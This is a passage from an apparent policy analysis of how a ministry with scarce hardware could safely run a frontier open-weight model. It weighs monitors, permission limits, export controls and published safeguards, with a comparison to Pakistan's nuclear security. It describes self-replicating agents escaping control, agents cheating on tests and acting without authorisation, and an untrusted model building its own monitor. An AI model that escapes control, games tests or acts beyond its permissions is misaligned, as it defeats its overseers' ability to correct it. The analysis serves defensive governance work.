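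The following table shows what each of these limits would mean for the ministry's three jobs.

| Substitute | Tax-office code | Diplomatic cables | Network management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | An engineer reviews each repair before installing it | An official compares some summaries with the originals | Only for changes that can wait |
| No network connection | Possible, if a person carries the code across | Possible, if a person brings the cables in | Impossible |
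| Narrow permissions | The agent edits a copy of the program and never touches live records | The agent reads one folder and cannot send messages | The agent can inspect settings but not change them |
| Fixed rules | Block commands that alter live records | Little use, because the danger is in the wording | Block changes to access rights |
| Fewer tasks | Keep minor repairs | Keep routine cables | Leave to people |

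These limits come from ordinary computer security, and most of the experience with them concerns agents that malfunction or are taken over by attackers. Casper and Mindermann state that the agent controls they survey do not address agents that work exactly as built and effectively pursue misaligned goals. Taking away an agent's access should still reduce the harm it can do, whatever its aims. But a more capable agent may find a gap in a limit that holds against a clumsy one, so the ministry should prefer limits that remove an ability to those that only forbid its use.

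The simplest option is to give the model fewer tasks. The minister could drop network management, which suffers most under every other limit and is where the model could do the most damage. The model could still save staff time by writing code on an isolated machine and summarising routine cables, and a person would see the results before they had any effect.

The ministry can also decline to run the model. This removes all danger from that model, but the ministry also loses everything the minister hoped to gain from it. The ministry can reverse the decision later, because the weights can be stored on a disk indefinitely. The engineers could wait until they had a second server or better evidence about a monitor, and use a weaker model for the cables in the meantime.

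## Whether scarce hardware lowers the danger, and what outsiders could supply

A ministry that lacks the computing power to run a monitor usually cannot run many copies of the frontier model either. This shortage makes everyone safer if harm grows with the amount of work the model does, but if one copy in the wrong place can do serious damage, the shortage mainly removes safeguards.

### The argument that scarcity protects

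1. The harm a model can do grows with the amount of work it does.
2. That amount depends on how many copies run and how fast each one works.
3. Copying a model's weights does not bring any hardware with it.
4. A state with little hardware can therefore do less harm with a model than its developer could.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it. But models increasingly get their best results by reasoning at length, which takes more computation for each task. If a model needs 100 times as much, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. Anyone running stolen or open weights has to pay for that computation too, so Ord expects this trend to make stolen weights less valuable and open weights less dangerous.

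A shortage can also make each answer worse. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference computation improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. An operator that can spend only a hundredth of the usual inference computation on a task would get results like those of a model trained with a twenty-fifth of the computation.

Part of this argument is out of date. Ord described a scenario in which training stalled near the level of GPT-4 and nearly all further gains came from inference. DeepSeek V4 Pro has since become far better at coding with almost no change in the hardware it needs, although it may produce more text for each task. Weights can therefore become much more valuable to an operator who keeps the same server.

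The argument works best for harm that happens at random. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one of every 100,000 tasks, and each task takes 50,000 tokens of writing. At the speeds already given for Kimi K3, a year of continuous work would bring:

| Operator | Tasks per year | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow machine | 2,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Two servers with 16 H200s | 93,000 | 0.9 | 60% |
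| Small cluster | 1.5 million | 15 | Almost certain |
| Small cluster with a monitor that stops 80% of disasters | 1.5 million | 3 | 95% |

The cluster's monitor would have to stop about 94 per cent of disasters for the cluster to cause as few as the two unmonitored servers. A small workload with no monitor can therefore be safer than a large one with a fairly good monitor.

But the table uses the same mix of tasks for every operator. A ministry that can complete only five tasks a day will choose the work that matters most to it over routine letters, and a fault in that work is likely to do more harm.

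### The argument that scarcity removes the margin

1. Safeguards use memory, computing time and staff that the main work does not need.
2. An operator with scarce hardware has little of these left over.
3. One copy of a model can do serious damage if it has the right access.
4. Scarcity can therefore remove most of the protection and leave much of the danger.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, takes the third premise furthest. It claims that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing one capable agent without safeguards. In the paper's scenario, the agent copies itself to other data centres and steals money to pay for more, so its first owner's hardware no longer limits it.

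That scenario is speculative, but researchers have examined parts of it. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, found no decisive barrier to uncontrolled agents multiplying into the thousands or millions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of the separate skills a model would need to obtain computing power elsewhere. Neither source shows that a model has spread from a government server this way. A full copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need another machine with about a terabyte of fast memory.

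The third premise does not depend on the model spreading, though. An agent that administers the ministry's network could, with the necessary permissions, delete every official's account with one command. It could do this as quickly running on a single server as in a large data centre.

### Which work needs many copies

The two arguments fit different kinds of work.

| Use of the model | Does it need scale? | Reason |
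|---|---|---|
| Reading all of a country's messages | Yes | Text arrives faster than a small machine can read it |
| Developing new AI models | Yes | The experiments need hardware of their own |
| Attacking many organisations at once | Mostly | Each target takes up an agent's time |
| Writing political posts | Hardly | A batch of 50 short posts is only a few thousand tokens |
| Writing surveillance or weapons software | No | The finished program runs without the model |
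| Administering a network | No | One command can affect every user |
| Summarising a sensitive cable | No | One misleading sentence may be enough |

Scarce hardware protects the population from individual surveillance but gives little protection to the people a government most wants to watch. Mali has roughly 25 million SIM cards, and a model running on the two H200 servers would need more than five years to write a 1,000-token profile of each owner. It could profile 100 journalists and opposition politicians in 11 minutes, and the slow machine could do it in nine hours.

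A small operator can also put all its computing power into one problem. In a month, the two servers could generate about 380 million tokens, 7,600 times as many as the 50,000-token task used above. Ord expects extra inference to help most with long tasks and tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. With many of the methods available in early 2025, though, results stopped improving beyond a certain amount of computation.

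According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), smaller models can match larger ones, within limits, if they get more computation at inference. The ministry could in principle improve a small monitor this way, but it lacks the spare computation. Strengthening the monitor would also make it harder to justify trusting it on the basis of its weakness.

### Laboratories and everyone else

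Many researchers who study loss of control expect it to appear first inside the leading laboratories, which have the most capable models and the most chips, and may give their own agents broad internal access. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a general reason to expect this order. In its model, the largest investor in computing reaches a new capability first. Smaller investors follow as efficiency improves, but by then the leader has moved further ahead.

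There is some evidence of the behaviour that worries these researchers. In *Landmark new METR report*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, discusses METR's study of whether AI agents could start running without permission inside the companies that built them. METR found agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that training rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem.

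Critics reply that this focus neglects everyone who will run similar models later. The usual view assumes that a laboratory would notice a serious problem and tell the world, which would prevent the release of dangerous open models. But a secretive company might say nothing, and researchers disagree about what evidence would count as a serious warning. Even after a clear warning, another company could release its own model, and governments have not firmly committed to preventing this.

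Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 of unauthorised actions by its models weakens the first of these objections. It does not show that companies disclose everything, or that a disclosure would stop anyone else's release.

In response to the critics, researchers who work on safeguards point out that their research has to assume an operator who wants to use the safeguards, because nobody else would adopt them. This does not imply that all operators will be careful. They also argue that the world is better off if its most powerful developers control their models, even if others do not, because the controlled models can help defend against the uncontrolled ones.

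The second reply supports putting laboratories first, but it gives the ministry limited reassurance. Although a well-controlled model in California might help contain an agent that attacked foreign computers, it would not detect false entries in a tax database it could not access.

Others note that a released model can become more dangerous with age. Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024. By early 2025, researchers had found that about a thousand worked examples were enough to teach such a model to reason at length. Nobody knew how to do this with so few examples when the model came out. A state that keeps old weights may therefore be able to do more with them later. The state can also wait for better safeguards, but it has to choose to adopt them.

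Neither side's assumptions fit low-capacity states well. Critics of the focus on laboratories worry mainly about companies and individuals, and tend to assume that governments will have the money and motive for basic precautions. *Why Steal Model Weights?* is a short overview that its author, Banerjee, describes as hastily written. Banerjee is unconcerned about less capable thieves because nation-states would be worse. The ministry has a nation-state's access to records and networks, but few of the technical staff that Banerjee assumes a nation-state has.

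### Whether a state would use a monitor if it had one

Recent cases suggest that some security agencies and weapons builders would not make monitoring a priority. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people who used Claude in place of engineers. They were customers of a hosted service, and Anthropic banned their accounts when it discovered the activity. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such use is. The cases also concern people misusing a model, rather than a model pursuing its own aims.

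In Mali, one customer, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered all three national mobile operators. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the customer asked to have the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes reports on individual phone numbers.

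A monitor might meet the same resistance. Its logs would record officials' requests as well as the agent's actions, and an agency that doesn't want judges to see its requests may not want a record of them. A state with stolen weights has an even stronger motive for secrecy, because every extra engineer who works on the safeguards could reveal the theft.

In the other case, a group in northern Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. After a test rocket apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

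The group wanted its code checked but gave the job to another copy of the same model, which could share the first one's faults. The members apparently thought Claude might make mistakes but did not question its loyalty. A government could easily assume the same of a model that had obeyed every request for months.

The group's quick return shows how urgency works against oversight. A monitor that held each repair until the next morning would have delayed these people by a day. On a larger scale, *Superintelligence Strategy* says that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control. By comparison, it says, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A tax office is not in such a race, but a government at war might think it was in one.

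A lack of engineers may be the hardest obstacle to remove. A state that uses AI because it has nobody to write the software probably has nobody to set up and test a monitor either. If it asked the frontier model to build the monitor instead, it would be relying on an untrusted model to build the check on itself.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni group's requests. An operator that runs a model from its own copy of the weights has no outside company to block any of its requests. The Malian platform already ran on local models in the agency's own buildings, so the ban stopped further help from Claude but left the finished system working.

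States also have reasons to monitor. A government loses money if its agent corrupts the tax records, and an intelligence service may distrust any foreign model. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that companies could claim to have put backdoors in their weights, whether or not they had. A thief who believed this would have reason to watch the model closely or leave it alone. Officials may be quicker to pay for a monitor because they fear foreign sabotage than because of any theory about misaligned AI.

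### What outsiders could do

Other governments, AI companies and research institutes can try to keep models and chips away from low-capacity states, or help those that already have them. The choices affect safeguards differently:

| Measure | Effect on who can run a model | Effect on safeguards | What the operator must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Fewer operators with stolen models | None for models already held or openly released | Nothing |
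| Deny hardware | Fewer and smaller operators | May use up the margin for safeguards | Whatever suppliers and inspectors ask |
| Publish tested monitors | Little direct effect | Gives operators a candidate with evidence | Nothing |
| Offer evaluation help | Could encourage some operators | Fits the tests to local work and languages | That it has a model, and often what it uses it for |

Securing the weights has the fewest side effects on safeguards. But *Superintelligence Strategy* considers protection against superpowers implausible and aims to stop terrorist groups and insiders. A poor state with a good intelligence service might still steal the weights. Security also doesn't help once a developer publishes a model. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release powerful models in stages, increasing openness only when they can demonstrate safety. That could keep some future models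 from unprepared users, but it can't undo the release of Kimi K3.

### How denying hardware can squeeze safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. New firmware could let a chip estimate its location and shut down in an unauthorised country, or stop working unless its permission was regularly renewed. According to the paper, these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

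These measures would probably limit large clusters more than single servers. They may also only delay the spread of a given capability, since under the model of computing efficiency described earlier, more actors can reach it as its cost falls. A delay is still useful if somebody uses it to develop and test better monitors.

Denial has this side effect when it leaves an operator with some hardware but less than it wanted. Suppose the ministry plans to buy two H200 servers, one for DeepSeek V4 Pro and one for a trusted fallback model and extra versions of difficult steps. If export controls block the second purchase, the ministry loses half its planned hardware and all the capacity it had set aside for those safeguards, but the main model can still do as much work as planned. Export controls would reduce that work only if they also blocked the first server.

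How much denying hardware weakens safeguards therefore depends on what the operator cuts first. A cautious ministry would reduce its main work and keep the monitor running, but the Malian and Yemeni cases give little reason to expect every agency to do so.

A hardware shortage would affect small monitors less than other safeguards. An 8-billion-parameter monitor can run on a consumer graphics card, which American chip controls probably do not cover. Larger trusted models, and safeguards that run the main model repeatedly, need the restricted hardware.

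No published study appears to measure this effect. The closest argument is in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. The paper argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smugglers, offshore providers and private machines, where nobody can inspect what they do. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under eight months. This supports the claim that demand survives restrictions, but does not show whether the buyers ran monitors.

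Gomes argues for leaving weights open and building safeguards into the hardware, so that compliance can be checked on the chips that run the models. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee this. Gomes also describes a middle course of restricting models but subsidising access to monitored cloud computing. The tax office might accept such access if the government could tolerate having its records abroad, but a state with stolen weights would not upload them to a monitored cloud.

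### Publishing monitors and offering evaluation help

An outside institute could instead publish a small monitor tested for this job. The release would need the weights and their checksum, a compressed version for consumer graphics cards, and instructions that a general computer engineer could follow. It should also include test results for tasks like repairing tax software, in several languages, with examples of faults the monitor missed. Testing on the scale described earlier might cost about $1 million a year, and dozens of governments could use the results. No organisation appears to have released such a package.

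The main advantage of a public monitor is that a state can download it without admitting anything. North Korea would not invite British evaluators to inspect a stolen model, and sanctions might prevent them from going, but North Korean engineers could still copy a public file. They would have to decide whether to trust its publisher, and endorsements from institutes in rival countries might help.

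Direct help with evaluation would serve the ministry better if both sides could agree to it. Visiting specialists could test the monitor on real requests in the local language and find mistakes in the set-up. They would also learn what the state does with its model, so many governments would refuse.

The objection to both kinds of help is that they make having a frontier model easier or more attractive. A minister who had decided against running DeepSeek V4 Pro might change his mind if a free monitor came with a respectable institute's test results. The help would then add new operators even as it reduced the danger from existing ones.

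A simple calculation shows when it would still be worthwhile. Let n be the number of existing operators, a the share of them that adopt the monitor, and s the share of expected harm that it prevents. Suppose the help attracts m new operators, all of whom use the monitor and would otherwise be as dangerous as the rest. Total harm falls if

m < nas / (1 − s)

If half of ten existing operators adopt the monitor, the limit is 20 new operators when the monitor prevents 80 per cent of harm, five when it prevents half, and one when it prevents a fifth. If officials gave their agents wider permissions because a monitor was watching, the share of harm prevented, s, could fall to zero or below, and the help would be a mistake even if it attracted no new operators. The objection is therefore weak if the monitor works well, but strong if people are reassured by a monitor that prevents little harm.

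For open models, there is another reason to doubt that help would attract many new operators. Anyone can already download the weights, and a lack of hardware usually stops poor states from running them. A free monitor would sway only officials who had the hardware and were holding back out of caution.

### The precedent of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan’s Nuclear Stockpile*, judged that substantial American assistance had left Pakistan's arsenal largely safe and secure in peacetime, but also described the arsenal as large and growing. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons* similarly reports that Pakistan has taken steps to raise confidence in the arsenal's security while producing more nuclear material and new types of weapon.

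Lewis's judgement supports helping a state that will keep a dangerous technology anyway. The growth of Pakistan's arsenal could support the objection, but it does not show that help with security caused the growth. Pakistan designed its weapons to deter India, which was expanding its own arsenal.

Critics of wider American aid say it creates a bad incentive. According to an argument published by the Rising Powers Initiative, Pakistan gained from making others feel insecure about its arsenal, because their fear kept the assistance coming. A state could try something similar with AI by advertising how badly it guarded its model. That would be more tempting if donors offered money or hardware than if they posted a free monitor online.

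Earlier American policy toward Pakistan shows the risk of mixed motives. According to the security website War on the Rocks, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme because it wanted an ally against the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration then justified selling F-16 fighters by arguing that stronger conventional forces would remove Pakistan's need for nuclear weapons, but Pakistan built nuclear weapons anyway. A great power might similarly overlook how a useful ally ran its AI, and describe the hardware it supplied as a contribution to safety.

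Recipients can be suspicious too. Perkovich (2011) explained that many Pakistanis thought American offers were insincere and feared that the United States would learn sensitive details and share them with India. An article from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, proposed a coordinated assistance programme even though Pakistan's government had said it would not tolerate foreign help.

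That proposal was based on Cooperative Threat Reduction, a program through which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure or dismantle their weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* reports that the republics giving up their weapons were more open to the program than Russia, which was keeping its weapons and where some critics suspected a plot to undermine them. A state determined to keep its frontier model would probably react more like Russia.

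The comparison with nuclear security fails in three respects. A monitor watches a model that might have aims of its own, while nuclear security mostly keeps people away from a weapon. A monitor on one server also does nothing about other copies of the same weights, a problem that warheads don't pose. Finally, a state may be able to keep a stolen model secret, whereas the world already knew that Pakistan had nuclear weapons when it discussed how to secure them.

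A reliable monitor could also let the ministry use its agent for work that had seemed too risky, whereas better locks do not give a warhead everyday uses. In that respect, the objection is stronger for AI than it was for Pakistan's arsenal. Suspicion of the helper is less of an obstacle, however, because the ministry can test a published monitor in its own building, while securing an arsenal may require letting foreign specialists see sensitive sites.
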